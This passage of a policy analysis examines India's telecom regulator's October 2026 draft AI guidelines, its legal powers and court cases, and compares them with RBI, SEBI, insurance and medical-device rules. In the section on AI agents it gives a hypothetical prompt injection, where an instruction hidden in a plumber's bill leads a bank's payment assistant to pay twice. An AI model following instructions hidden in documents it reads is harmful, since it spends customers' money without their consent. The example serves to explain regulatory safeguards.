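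A medical clinic might make 150 short calls each morning to confirm appointments, a pattern that looks like telemarketing. If the filter flagged these calls, the clinic could lose all its phone lines. Its patients would notice only that nobody had called. Like any blocked customer, the clinic would struggle to contest the decision unless the operator explained it.

TRAI is responsible for part of this danger because its proposal would make the filter's mistakes so serious. COAI also wants to rely on the filters more. If both get their way, it becomes harder to argue that only operators should check how often the filters are wrong. Jio acknowledged in 2022 that incorrect AI decisions can exclude people from services. Lahoti told the industry at COAI's own event in September that consumers need "effective redressal when something goes wrong", The Pioneer reported.

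The speed at which AI changes is still a good reason to keep technical detail out of the rules. A rule that prescribed how a spam filter should work would be out of date within a year or two. But TRAI could check the results without prescribing the method. For instance, it could have an independent auditor examine a random sample of blocked numbers every month, publish the share that each operator had blocked by mistake, and leave operators free to change their software. For a chatbot that explains data plans, a voluntary commitment is probably enough, because a customer who gets a bad answer can usually ask a person.

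## Whether a sector regulator's guidelines can bind companies

If TRAI publishes the October draft as guidelines and does nothing more, a telecom company that ignores them will probably not break any law. Free Press Journal called human oversight and incident reporting "mandatory" in its headline, but ended by saying that the proposals "have not yet become binding requirements". The end of the consultation will not by itself make them binding, because TRAI can bind a company only by using a power that Parliament has given it.

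In the official statement, as IANS reported it, TRAI announces its decision to frame guidelines but does not cite a section of its Act that allows binding orders. The newspaper accounts do not mention one either. If the final text does cite such a section, the document could bind companies even though it is called "guidelines".

### What the TRAI Act allows

TRAI's recommendations are not binding. Under the TRAI Act (Government of India text, current to 17 November 2025), the government must ask for TRAI's advice on the terms of a new licence, and TRAI has 60 days to give it. If the government is inclined to reject or change the advice, it must send it back to TRAI, which has 15 days to reconsider. The government then makes the final decision. DoT would therefore have to consider any AI conditions that TRAI recommended for telecom licences, but it could still refuse them.

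Under section 12, TRAI can order a company in writing to supply any information about its affairs, and can appoint people to investigate the company. Once an investigation starts, the company's officers and anyone who has had business dealings with them must produce the relevant documents. This probably includes suppliers of AI software. TRAI could demand to see the test results for an equipment maker's traffic model, even though it may have little power over how the model is designed.

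Section 13 lets TRAI issue directions, which companies must obey. When Parliament amended the Act in 2000, it confined directions to a list of regulatory functions that does not include AI. The listed functions include making companies comply with their licences, connect their networks properly, meet standards for quality of service and fulfil universal service obligations.

TRAI can also make regulations under section 36 to carry out the purposes of the Act, which include protecting consumers and the orderly growth of the industry. It must publish them in the official gazette, and the government must lay them before both Houses of Parliament for 30 days of sittings. The two Houses can agree to change or annul a regulation. Parliament would therefore have a say over a TRAI regulation on AI that it does not have over guidelines.

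The fines for disobeying a direction are small. Section 29 sets a maximum of 100,000 rupees for a first offence and 200,000 for a later one, plus up to 200,000 for each day the offence continues. The section mentions only directions, so a company that breaks a regulation faces this fine only if it also disobeys a direction to comply.

Some TRAI regulations, including those on spam, set "financial disincentives", which are charges that TRAI itself demands from operators that don't comply. These are separate from the fines in the Act. If TRAI turned the October draft into a regulation, it could try to add such charges and make them larger than those fines.

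### Which AI duties TRAI could enforce

The list in the Act doesn't include AI, so TRAI would have to connect each duty to something the list does include. Quality of service is the most useful item, because software that manages network traffic badly can drop calls, and TRAI has regulated dropped calls for years.

The Act also lists subjects on which TRAI may only advise the government, including "technological improvements" in services and the type of equipment that companies use. Operators could argue that TRAI can recommend rules about AI models but not impose them, because such rules concern technology and equipment. This argument would be fairly strong against a direction to buy a particular kind of model, but weaker against a direction to keep emergency calls working whatever software companies use. Lahoti's preference for rules about outcomes is therefore good legal strategy as well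 as good policy.

The links in the table below are judgements based on the wording of the Act.

| Duty in the October draft | Closest basis for a binding order | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test and supervise traffic software | Quality of service | Strong, since failures affect calls directly |
| Report serious incidents | The power to demand information, and quality of service | Strong |
| Test spam filters | TRAI's existing spam regulations | Fairly strong |
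| Handle data securely and lawfully | Compliance with the licence | Strong where the licence already covers the data |
| Have an officer approve every chatbot | Quality of service | Weak for simple chatbots |
| Set up a committee and a board-approved policy | Quality of service, indirectly | Weak, unless TRAI can show that service depends on them |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest duty to make binding, because the limits on directions do not apply to TRAI's power to demand information. TRAI could send every operator a written order to report critical and high-severity AI incidents. The Act calls such a demand an "order", but section 29 punishes violations of "directions", so it may not cover operators that violate the order. TRAI could avoid this dispute by also issuing a direction, at least for incidents that disrupt service.

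The draft's provisions on the committee and the board policy are harder to make binding, although they look the most like law. TRAI would have to persuade a court that it needs to shape a company's internal organisation to protect phone service. It would have more scope to do this through a regulation than through a direction, because the Supreme Court has read section 36 broadly.

### How far the Supreme Court lets TRAI go

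The generous reading comes from a case between TRAI and BSNL, the state-owned operator. BSNL, COAI and another industry association had appealed, and the Court agreed to decide whether the telecom tribunal could hear challenges to TRAI's regulations, according to the judgment on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. On 6 December 2013 the Court ruled that the tribunal could not, according to Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *SC on powers of TRAI and TDSAT*. Law reports usually date the case to 2014.

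The Court reached that answer by reading TRAI's power to make regulations broadly. Section 36 gives TRAI a general power and lists a few particular subjects, mostly meetings, registers and fees. The Court held that the general power is not limited by this list or controlled by the sections on TRAI's functions and directions, although a regulation must still be consistent with the Act.

BSNL v TRAI therefore helps TRAI more than it restrains it. An AI regulation that protected telephone customers would not fail merely because the Act doesn't mention AI. The case also determines where a company would have to complain. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Telecom Disputes TDSAT JurisPrudence* explains that a company can appeal to the tribunal against a direction within 30 days, on grounds such as unreasonableness or procedural unfairness. The booklet says companies can also appeal against regulations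 there, but since the BSNL ruling they have had to challenge regulations in a High Court.

The main cautionary precedent for TRAI is COAI v TRAI. In October 2015, TRAI made a regulation requiring mobile operators to credit callers one rupee for each dropped call, up to three a day. The operators challenged it and lost in the Delhi High Court, but the Supreme Court struck the regulation down on 11 May 2016.

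The regulation conflicted with TRAI's own standards and evidence. TRAI's quality rules allowed an average of up to 2 percent dropped calls, so an operator could meet the standard and still have to pay. A TRAI technical paper had attributed more than a third of dropped calls to causes on the customer's side, yet the regulation treated every dropped call as the operator's fault. The Court found the regulation arbitrary and beyond TRAI's powers. It also found that TRAI had not been transparent enough, because it had not properly answered the operators' objections.

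TRAI could easily repeat the mistake with AI. For example, it might make operators pay 100 rupees to everyone whose number a spam filter wrongly blocked, while setting an acceptable error rate of one in ten thousand. An operator that stayed within that rate would still owe money for errors TRAI had allowed, much as with dropped calls. TRAI would do better to require payment only above the rate, or only when the operator failed to restore a number promptly after a complaint.

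The ruling also bears on the draft's broad principle that operators are accountable for whatever their AI does. The principle is fairly harmless on its own, but if TRAI attached automatic payments to it, an operator could challenge them by pointing to failures caused by a supplier, a customer or a storm. A duty to record and report incidents is much safer from challenge, because the operator fully controls whether it files a report.

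Under COAI v TRAI, TRAI needs evidence about who causes a problem before it makes anyone pay for it. TRAI can still require compensation, as it now does with rebates for long outages. The TRAI Act requires it to be transparent in everything it does, so it should also publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the comments on the October draft, especially if it may later turn the draft into a regulation.

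A third case shows how TRAI enforces an existing rule. On 16 June 2008, Polimer Cable Network, a company in Tamil Nadu, cut off the television signals of four local cable operators. TRAI also regulates cable television, and its regulations required three weeks' notice. According to RawLaw's *Supreme Court Says Telecom Regulator Can Order Restoration of TV Signals Disconnected*, TRAI directed Polimer to restore the signals and Polimer claimed that it had, but the police then reported finding a non-functional cable hanging outside the control room instead of a proper connection.

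TRAI asked Polimer to explain why TRAI should not file a criminal complaint against it. Polimer went to the tribunal instead, which held that TRAI had no right to intervene in a dispute between companies. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 24 July 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *TRAI’s Power to Enforce Telecom Regulations* (2026). The Court held that TRAI's regulations are binding law and that TRAI may direct companies to obey both the regulations and the terms of their licences. It reasoned that TRAI could otherwise write rules but do nothing when a company broke them.

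The Court also limited TRAI's powers. TRAI may form a preliminary view that a company has disobeyed it and take the matter to a criminal court, but only that court can find the company guilty and impose the fine in section 29. It is less clear how this affects the financial disincentives that TRAI collects under its own regulations. TRAI also cannot settle claims under private contracts, so an operator and its AI supplier would have to go elsewhere to resolve a dispute over who should pay for an outage.

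The ruling is good for TRAI in principle, and it came at a helpful time, three months before the October draft. But it came 18 years after the screens went blank, and it confirmed only that TRAI had been entitled to issue the direction and ask Polimer for an explanation. An operator with good lawyers could use a similar delay to keep a faulty AI system running until the technology was obsolete.

### A binding rule on AI since 2023

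TRAI has already used its binding powers on AI. On 13 June 2023 it directed mobile and fixed-line operators to use AI and machine learning to detect spam. The systems had to adapt to new spamming patterns and techniques. Operators also had to share their findings with each other and tell TRAI what they had done to comply.

The direction had firm legal support because TRAI's 2018 regulations on commercial communications already required operators to run systems for detecting spammers, and the direction told them how to do so. It applied to a defined group of companies and concerned one use of AI. The October draft covers nearly every use of AI in telecoms and, as far as the news reports show, is not based on any existing regulation.

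The results look good, but the evidence is thin. Lahoti said in March 2026 that operators were using AI effectively to flag fraud and spam, and he credited TRAI's regulatory framework, according to The Hitavada. In February he gave a daily total of suspected spam, which measures how much the filters flag but not how often they are wrong. TRAI's contribution is also hard to judge, because operators had a commercial reason to offer spam protection anyway.

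Operators may have been slow to comply with TRAI's direction that they all use AI to identify and block spam. Airtel announced its network-wide AI spam filter in September 2024, 15 months after the direction. Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules*, which covers the changes proposed in 2026, reports that "some" operators had started using AI for this purpose. The article may just be loosely worded, but someone still needs to check that companies follow a binding rule.

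TRAI has ordered operators to use AI against spam, but it would only advise them, through guidelines, to check that this AI treats customers fairly. An operator could therefore breach the 2023 direction by switching off its filter because it was blocking too many doctors and delivery drivers, but would only be ignoring guidelines if it left the filter on and never counted the filter's mistakes.

TRAI could close the gap without waiting for a wider AI framework. Its pending amendment to the 2018 regulations could require operators to test the filters for wrongful blocking, tell blocked customers what happened and offer them a human review. These requirements would bind operators as soon as the amendment took effect and would cover the AI that is perhaps most likely to harm an individual customer.

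### How DoT could make the duties binding

DoT could turn much more of the October draft into law, because it sets the conditions under which companies may operate. It could amend its rules to require every authorised company to have an AI committee, assess its systems before use and report serious incidents. It would not have to prove that each duty concerns quality of service, though a court could still strike down an arbitrary condition.

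Many companies still hold older licences, so DoT would have to change those too. The Unified Licence lets DoT modify the terms when it considers this necessary in the public interest, for national security or for the proper running of the network. If DoT changed only the new rules, an operator could avoid the AI duties for years by keeping its old licence, while a competitor with an authorisation would have to comply.

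A DoT condition would also strengthen TRAI's position. TRAI can issue directions to make companies comply with their licences, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the Polimer case. If DoT made the AI committee a licence condition, TRAI could direct a company to set one up without having to explain how the committee relates to service quality.

The change from licences to authorisations creates a technical problem. The TRAI Act defines a "licensee" as a company licensed under the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, which the Telecommunications Act, 2023 replaces. The 2023 Act also amends the TRAI Act, but by November 2025 only the amendment on who may become TRAI's chairman or a member had taken effect. If the government did not update the definition when it introduced authorisations in June 2026, a company with a new authorisation might claim that TRAI cannot direct it. The claim would probably fail,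 because under the General Clauses Act of 1897 courts generally read a reference to a repealed provision as a reference to the one that replaced it. However, settling the question in court could take several years.

TRAI usually gets its text into DoT's conditions by recommending it. DoT may be more receptive than it was to the 2023 recommendations, because this time it could carry out the advice itself and the advice would follow national policy. DoT could also copy TRAI's final guidelines into its rules nearly word for word, which would be quick but unwise for some duties. For example, guidelines can reasonably call for "appropriate" human supervision because companies can use their judgement, but a company that could lose its authorisation needs to know what "appropriate" means.

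The government can also give TRAI written directions on questions of policy, and it decides which questions count as policy. It must let TRAI comment first where practicable. It could use this power to tell TRAI to put the AI duties into a regulation, or to hold them back until Parliament has considered an AI law.

### One unreported incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a flood hits a district served by the imaginary operator with ten million subscribers. The operator's traffic software moves capacity away from the district, and emergency calls fail for three hours. Engineers record the failure as a critical incident, but a manager who fears bad publicity decides not to tell TRAI. A newspaper uncovers the story 60 days later.

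Under plain guidelines, the operator has ignored TRAI's advice but probably committed no offence by keeping quiet about the failure. TRAI can now order it to explain the failure and can send investigators to examine its records. It can also direct the operator to fix the software, since failed emergency calls are clearly a matter of service quality. The operator would face a fine only if it disobeyed that direction. TRAI would eventually get its information, but two months too late to warn other operators that use the same software.

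**A TRAI direction.** In this scenario, TRAI has directed operators to report critical AI incidents within 24 hours. It asks the company for an explanation, then files a complaint with a magistrate. The maximum fine for a first offence is 100,000 rupees, or 0.01 rupees per subscriber. If the magistrate treats the failure to report as a continuing offence, 60 days could add 12 million rupees, bringing the total to about 1.2 rupees per subscriber.

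The operator might argue that its staff made an honest mistake, but it is uncertain whether that defence would work. RawLaw describes section 29 as punishing wilful disobedience, but the Act uses the word "wilfully" in its section on disobeying the tribunal, not in section 29. The manager may also be at risk, because section 30 makes an officer guilty of the offence if their consent or neglect led to it. A personal criminal case would worry most executives more than a fine their employer could easily pay.

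If DoT makes the reporting duty a condition of the operator's authorisation, the 2023 Act provides for a government adjudicating officer to investigate any breach. The officer can order the company to remedy the breach and impose a penalty of up to 50 million rupees for the most severe breaches, or 5 rupees per subscriber. The government can bring the Act into force in stages, so a company would have to check that the penalty sections are in force as well as those on authorisations. An operator with an older licence would instead face the penalties in its licence agreement.

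The officer can also recommend that the government suspend, shorten or revoke the authorisation. These sanctions are far more serious than any of the fines, but DoT would be very reluctant to shut down a network with ten million customers over one missing report, and the operator's lawyers would know that. A large penalty and an order to hand over every incident record from the past year would be a more credible threat.

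## Whether other regulators are taking the same path

Two of India's financial regulators have taken a path close to TRAI's. On 3 December 2026, six days after TRAI's comment period ended, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued final guidance on the models that banks and other lenders use, including AI models. The securities regulator has had a short binding rule on AI since 2025. The insurance regulator had no AI rules of its own as of late 2025. In medicine, by contrast, the government licenses each device, including software, before anyone can sell it.

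### From loan models to all models

RBI started with lending, in a draft circular dated 5 August 2024. *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* covered the calculations, or models, that lenders use to choose borrowers, price loans and estimate losses. Each lender would need a board-approved policy, an inventory of its models and a check on every model by people who had not developed or selected it. A board committee would approve each model before use and any later change to its inputs or assumptions. The lender would be accountable for the results of models it bought.

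Most of this would make sense even without AI. A model that scores borrowers on their income and past repayments can become unreliable in a recession, whether it is a neural network or a short spreadsheet formula, and a bank that relies on it will lend to the wrong people.

RBI set up a committee on AI on 26 December 2024 and published its findings in August 2025, according to RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). The committee called its work the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI), and MeitY later adapted its seven principles for the whole country. Surveys for the report covered banks, other lenders and financial technology companies. Khaitan & Co (2025) report that 20.8 percent of the surveyed firms were using or developing AI. RBI therefore had a chance to set expectations before most lenders had adopted AI.

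Vikaspedia's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the committee recommended that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies, include AI in their audits and product approvals, improve incident reporting and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. These were recommendations to RBI and the industry, and many extended existing rules. The full report (RBI, 2025) has an annexure on AI additions to the Master Directions, RBI's binding rulebooks. Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector* explains that the committee also clarified how RBI's outsourcing guidelines apply to AI suppliers.

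On 24 June 2026, the RBI released a new draft, with comments due by 24 July (RBI, 2026). It traced the draft to the 2024 circular and the FREE-AI report, and widened the scope from credit models to every model a lender uses. A companion draft on data, released in July, would require a board-level Data Governance Committee, according to *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI.

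### What RBI expects of a lender

The June draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), applies to 11 kinds of institution, from large commercial banks to small rural co-operatives. It does not cover non-bank payment companies. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that RBI covered these companies in November in a separate cybersecurity rulebook, which includes annual system audits and responds partly to vulnerabilities that AI creates.

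RBI defines a model by what it does, so a spreadsheet that works out the interest rate on a loan counts if the bank uses the result, even if the bank has never considered it a model. TRAI's October draft covers only AI, so an operator could argue that it excludes an old rule-based spam filter. RBI's definition avoids that argument but makes the inventory much longer. A large bank may have thousands of such spreadsheets, and under RBI's draft it should not use any model missing from the inventory. A retired model stays on the list for at least ten years.

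Each lender sorts its models into risk tiers. RBI bases the tiers on a model's materiality and complexity, and for AI also on how much the lender relies on the model and how much it can do on its own. Materiality includes the model's significance to the business, its effect on financial and operational outcomes, and its potential implications for consumers. EconoTimes reported almost the same three materiality factors, in the same order, from the October draft.

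RBI also says that one factor should not offset or dilute another. TRAI's draft seems to lack this safeguard, which TRAI could add by copying RBI's sentence. A bank that followed the principle could not let an average hide a serious danger to customers, as a telecom operator could with its fraud filter.

RBI also uses the risk tiers to decide who approves a model. The board's Risk Management Committee approves high-risk models, and the lender can delegate approval of the rest. According to news reports, the October draft requires the same approval by a designated officer for every system. RBI's arrangement focuses directors' time on the riskiest models, but it gives managers a reason to keep a model out of the top tier.

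Some experts wanted RBI to take that choice away from lenders. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer who founded the Indian Governance and Policy Project, told ThePrint (*A human firmly in the loop*, 2026) that lending algorithms should be high-risk at every institution. He also wanted standard tests for explainability and for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy. His point about lending is a good one, because two people with the same finances could apply to two banks, and only one bank might have treated its credit model as high-risk. A common risk tier for credit decisions would be easy to write and would still let each bank classify its other models.

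RBI is more practical than TRAI on changes to models. Any change needs a documented impact assessment, but only material changes, as defined by each lender, require the model to be validated and approved again. If a model updates itself, the lender sets limits on those updates and monitors the model more closely. The same rule would suit telecom traffic software that keeps learning from the live network.

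A lender has to validate a supplier's model independently, even if the supplier has certified it. The contract should give the lender enough technical documentation to do this, let both the lender and its supervisor audit the model, and let the lender end the arrangement. If the supplier discloses too little about an AI model, the lender should reduce the risk, for instance by limiting what it uses the model for.

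A small co-operative bank will struggle with this because it cannot negotiate audit rights with a large American AI company and probably employs nobody who can validate a language model. RBI wants lenders to apply the principles in proportion to their size and complexity, but it does not describe what a small bank may skip. The *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, lists proportionality and the validation of suppliers' models among the points open for comment. Small banks could perhaps share a validator.

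On paper, customers would do better under RBI's draft than under TRAI's. A bank should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, explain the system's limits and let them switch to a human. It should also set a standard of explainability for each AI model, with a higher standard for models that make important decisions or significantly affect customers. The bank sets its own threshold and may still use a model it cannot fully explain if it adds other controls, so DSCI overstates the rule when it calls explainability a "hard requirement".

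Lenders cannot literally follow RBI's statement that a lender "should not use any model that harms consumer", because every credit model sometimes rejects a person who would have repaid, which leaves that person worse off. RBI presumably means unfair or avoidable harm, and putting this in writing would help lenders.

### The kill switch

The shutdown provision got most of the headlines. RBI wants lenders to have ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". The lender would control the switch, and RBI could not turn off a bank's software itself, although it has other powers to order a bank to stop doing something.

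A kill switch is only useful if the bank can manage without the model. If a bank switches off a credit model that has started to reject everyone who applies in Tamil, it needs staff who can assess those loans by hand or an older model that still works. RBI's draft therefore includes a fallback in each lender's continuity plan. Turning off a faulty fraud filter is a harder decision, because it may expose more customers to theft than the filter was harming. A bank would be wise to decide in advance which models it would replace, restrict or stop.

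RBI's draft also considers the people who would use the switch. Staff who watch an accurate system for months tend to stop questioning it, which the draft calls automation bias. It also mentions decision fatigue and asks for overseers who know enough to challenge the model. TRAI's draft, as newspapers describe it, requires staff to monitor AI and intervene but does not specifically require a way to turn a system off. The omission is odd, given Lahoti's questions to the industry in September.

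RBI's June draft is weaker than the telecom draft on incident reporting, because it does not require lenders to report AI failures to RBI. Under the June draft, lenders should review incidents and near misses themselves and report breaches to the board's risk committee. RBI has separately required banks to report cyber incidents within hours since 2016, but that duty would not cover a credit model that rejects Tamil speakers without any security breach. RBI might learn of such a failure only at the next inspection or from press reports. TRAI would learn of a comparable failure in telecoms if the operator rated it as serious.

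### Legal force and the final text

RBI's 2024 draft would have been binding. It cited sections of the Banking Regulation Act, the Reserve Bank of India Act and the National Housing Bank Act, used "shall" for lenders' obligations, and gave lenders six months to validate existing credit models. RBI's June 2026 guidance is broader in scope but sets expectations rather than binding rules. It uses "should" and cites no statutory power, and if it conflicts with one of RBI's Directions, the Direction prevails.

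RBI probably did so because the scope had grown. A regulator can reasonably require every credit model to pass certain tests within six months, but that deadline would be unreasonable for every influential spreadsheet in every rural bank. The drawback is that credit, where a faulty model can harm a customer most, is also left to guidance. RBI could have kept binding rules for credit and used guidance for the rest.

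The final guidance appears very close to the draft. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) describes the same 11 kinds of institution, the same accountability for suppliers' models, board committee approval for high-risk models and a yearly review of the tiers. Lenders should still be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI. EconoTimes reports neither a common tier for lending algorithms, which is the change Garg wanted, nor a duty to report AI incidents to RBI. It describes the duties with "should", so the final text is almost certainly non-binding, like the draft.

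| Point | August 2024 draft | June 2026 draft | Final guidance, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Credit models | All models | All models, including AI |
| Wording of duties | "Shall", under named Acts | "Should", with no Act cited | "Should" |
| Who approves | A board committee, for every model | A board committee, for high-risk models | A board committee, for high-risk models |
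| Shutdown | Not covered | Lender can deactivate AI models | Lender can deactivate AI models |
| Further AI rules | Not mentioned | Possible | Possible, with no date |

Guidance from RBI still carries more weight than guidance from TRAI. RBI inspects banks regularly, and an inspector who finds no model inventory can ask why. Bankers also know that RBI can issue a binding direction under section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act if they ignore its advice. A bank that needs RBI's permission for new branches or products has good reason to stay on good terms with it. TRAI has less leverage of this kind because DoT issues the permissions that phone companies need.

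RBI took a little over four months from the end of its consultation to publish the final text. At that pace, TRAI would finish in early April 2027.

### AI agents

A traditional bank model takes in data and produces a number, which a person or another program uses. An AI agent works in several steps and may operate other software. Critics could argue that rules that treat each model separately miss what happens when an agent combines several models.

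Suppose a bank offers an assistant that pays customers' bills. It uses a language model to read the bills, a fraud model to check who is being paid and a payment system to send the money. Each might pass its own tests. But a dishonest plumber could hide an instruction to pay twice in a bill. The language model might follow it, and the fraud model might approve both payments because the customer has paid this plumber before.

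RBI's June draft covers some of this danger. It defines a model as a system, including interfaces and applications, so a bank could register the whole assistant as one model and test it as a whole. The bank's inventory should show which models depend on each other. A system's autonomy counts towards its risk tier, and customer-facing AI needs protection against prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions like the plumber's.

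The software vendor Melento concludes that RBI, unlike US regulators, brought autonomous agents within its rules from the outset. This is a fair reading of the definition but a generous one of the draft, which never mentions agents. RBI does not specifically ask banks to test the combined system as well as its parts, to restrict which tools an agent can use, or to cap what it can spend without a person's approval. The kill switch is little help once an agent has made a payment. According to Melento, Singapore's financial regulator has extended its newer guidelines to agents directly.

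The final guidance does not seem to meet the criticism. EconoTimes reports nothing in it about agents, though RBI may add AI requirements later.

RBI is aware of the problem. In a speech that RBI posted on its website on 7 December, four days after the guidance, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. described a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending. He asked whether that request also authorises the assistant to buy something or move funds, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). A bank's monitoring system may be unable to tell the customer's own payment from one the assistant made with the customer's login.

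The guidance covers models that lenders use, but this agent may come from a technology company that RBI does not supervise, so better model validation at the bank would help only a little. RBI would have to decide what proof of consent a bank needs when software makes a payment, and who bears the loss if the customer never agreed to it. These questions are as much about payments as about AI, so RBI can address them without waiting for a general AI law.

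### The securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stock exchanges, brokers, investment advisers and mutual funds. On 10 February 2025, it amended its regulations to make the firms it regulates solely responsible for the AI tools they use, whether they built or bought them. Firms are responsible for the security of investors' data, the output of the tools and compliance with the law, however little they use AI.

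SEBI's rule is binding and only a few lines long. If a broker rents an AI adviser that tells a retired teacher to put her savings into risky options, the broker cannot blame the software company. But the rule includes no instructions for testing the adviser beforehand. RBI, by contrast, gives lenders detailed but non-binding guidance. Investors are probably better served by SEBI's rule after they have lost money, and by RBI's guidance before then.

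SEBI's consultation paper of 20 June 2025 would supply some of the missing detail. SEBI proposed that senior managers with technical expertise oversee AI throughout its use, that firms test systems separately before putting them into operation, and that they keep a fallback plan. Firms would tell clients about AI that directly affects them, as in investment advice or automated trading, and explain its risks and limits. Their duties would be lighter for AI used only internally. The paper was still a proposal at the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether SEBI has since adopted a final version.

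SEBI has supervised automated decisions for much longer. It issued guidelines on algorithmic trading in 2012, when most trading programs followed fixed rules. In 2019 it began to collect regular reports from brokers, exchanges and fund managers on the AI they used. A SEBI circular of February 2025 on trading by ordinary investors requires exchanges to be able to stop orders from a particular algorithm with a kill switch. An exchange can do this even if the broker wants to continue, so the switch is more independent than the one RBI expects a bank to have for its own models.

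### Insurance

The Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India had issued no rulebook or guidelines specifically on AI as of late 2025. Insurers that used AI had to follow the regulator's general rules, such as those on cybersecurity, outsourcing and the treatment of policyholders.

General rules can effectively limit how companies use AI. In a May 2024 circular on health insurance, the insurance regulator barred insurers from rejecting a claim without a committee's approval and required them to tell the customer which policy terms they relied on. An insurer could therefore use AI to sort claims, but not to reject them without human review. The reported duties in TRAI's draft include neither human review nor a requirement to give reasons for a decision.

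The circular does not address AI that sets premiums or decides which customers to investigate for fraud. A person whose premium doubles because a model associates her postcode with bad health may never learn why. A committee that reviews rejected claims would not see the problem, so insurers would need the kind of fairness testing that RBI describes for banks.

### Hospitals and medical devices

Health officials rely more on product approval. Since April 2020, India's definition of a medical device has included software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis. Under the Medical Devices Rules, 2017, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, the national regulator of drugs and medical devices, assigns devices to one of four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). The maker or importer needs a licence.

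Software that looks for tumours in X-rays faces much stricter rules than telecom software would under the October draft. The maker needs outside permission before selling it and must report serious unexpected adverse events within 15 days. Officials can also suspend the maker's licence. These rules place most of the responsibility on the company that makes the software, whereas TRAI and the financial regulators hold the company using the software responsible.

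A good tumour detector may perform badly in a district hospital with old X-ray machines, and the maker's licence does not ensure that the hospital will notice. A phone company can notice that its software performs badly but may have no way to fix it. Hospitals would benefit from something like RBI's ongoing monitoring, and phone companies from a regulator that could deal with the developer directly.

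In October 2025 the device regulator published draft guidance to explain the existing licensing rules to makers of medical software. It is unclear whether it has published a final version. The Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body, issued ethical guidelines for AI in research and healthcare in 2023. These help ethics committees review studies, but they are not a licensing system. A hospital's appointment chatbot would normally fall outside the device rules because it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

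### The instruments compared

The table omits insurance, which had no AI instrument to compare as of late 2025. The RBI entries combine the reported final guidance with the June draft, and the TRAI entries follow newspaper accounts of its draft.

| | TRAI's October draft | RBI guidance | SEBI rule | SEBI proposals | Medical Devices Rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 30 October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 10 February 2025 | 20 June 2025 | 2017; wider software coverage from 2020 |
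| Draft or final | Draft | Final | Final | Draft as of late 2025 | Final |
| Binding? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Board duty | Approves the AI policy | Approves the framework; its committee approves high-risk models | None | None; senior managers oversee AI | None |
| Risk tiers | Company assigns high, medium or low | Lender designs and assigns the tiers | None | Lighter duties for internal uses | Regulator assigns class A to D |
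| Who answers for a supplier's system | The operator | The lender | The firm using it | The firm using it | Mainly the maker or importer |
| Incident reports to the regulator | Critical and high-severity incidents | None in the June draft | None in the rule | Glitches and breaches, as existing law requires | Serious unexpected adverse events |
| Power to shut a system down | Staff intervene; no shutdown duty reported | Lender can deactivate it | None in the rule | Fallback plans | Regulator can suspend the licence |

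TRAI's draft is closest to RBI's guidance, except on incidents and shutdown. The medical rules differ most from the rest, and are the only ones in the table under which an official outside the company assigns the risk class.

### Where the likenesses come from

Many of these duties are older than the national guidelines, which MeitY released in November 2025, so the guidelines cannot be the source of most of them. RBI proposed board policies, inventories, independent validation and accountability for suppliers' models in August 2024, and SEBI had also made its rule on responsibility for AI before the guidelines were released. The medical rules are older still. Influence ran mainly from RBI to MeitY, through the FREE-AI principles.

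RBI's 2026 documents support the same conclusion. RBI traced the June draft to its own committee and 2024 circular, and the draft mentions RBI's strategy document, Utkarsh 2029, but not the national guidelines. Garg told ThePrint that RBI's rules should align with MeitY's, which suggests he did not think the draft had settled the matter.

The banking ideas also began outside India. In 2011 the United States Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance on model risk that called for inventories, independent validation and board oversight. They defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical" theories to turn data into estimates. RBI's 2024 definition uses the same four adjectives in the same order. The American guidance divided a model into input, processing and reporting, and RBI's June 2026 definition has input,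 processing and output. Much of what Indian banks now read as AI governance comes from bank supervision in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, with additions for hallucinations and chatbots.

TRAI set out to apply the national guidelines, which help to explain why it wants incident reports, a requirement RBI left out of its June draft. But TRAI's draft rules resemble RBI's. Both drafts use the same three factors to set risk tiers, and both hold a company accountable for the outcomes of systems that it develops, buys or combines. TRAI's officials may have worked from RBI's June draft, which had been public for four months, or both regulators may have used the same older regulatory models.

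Accountability for suppliers is the best test of whose approach TRAI followed, because its possible sources disagree on this point. TRAI followed the financial regulators, RBI and SEBI, in making the regulated company responsible, whereas MeitY's committee wanted developers to bear part of the responsibility.

RBI's version depends on inspections, which are harder to copy. If a bank rates a dangerous model as low-risk, an inspector may examine the model and disagree. TRAI has no comparable routine for AI, and without one it would mostly see what operators chose to report. It already requires operators to have their billing systems audited, and it could add a sample of their AI systems to those audits, starting with a few that the operators had placed in the lowest tier.

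## What sector rules miss and what they duplicate

Even if TRAI borrowed the best parts of RBI's guidance, the two regulators would cover only telecoms and finance. A job applicant or crime suspect misjudged by an AI system has no sector regulator to complain to. A phone company, by contrast, must already report a cyberattack to two government bodies within six hours, and the October draft would add another report. Sector rules therefore don't yet form a coherent system, and most of India's binding rules on AI come from cross-sector laws on content, personal data and security.

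### AI uses with no sector regulator

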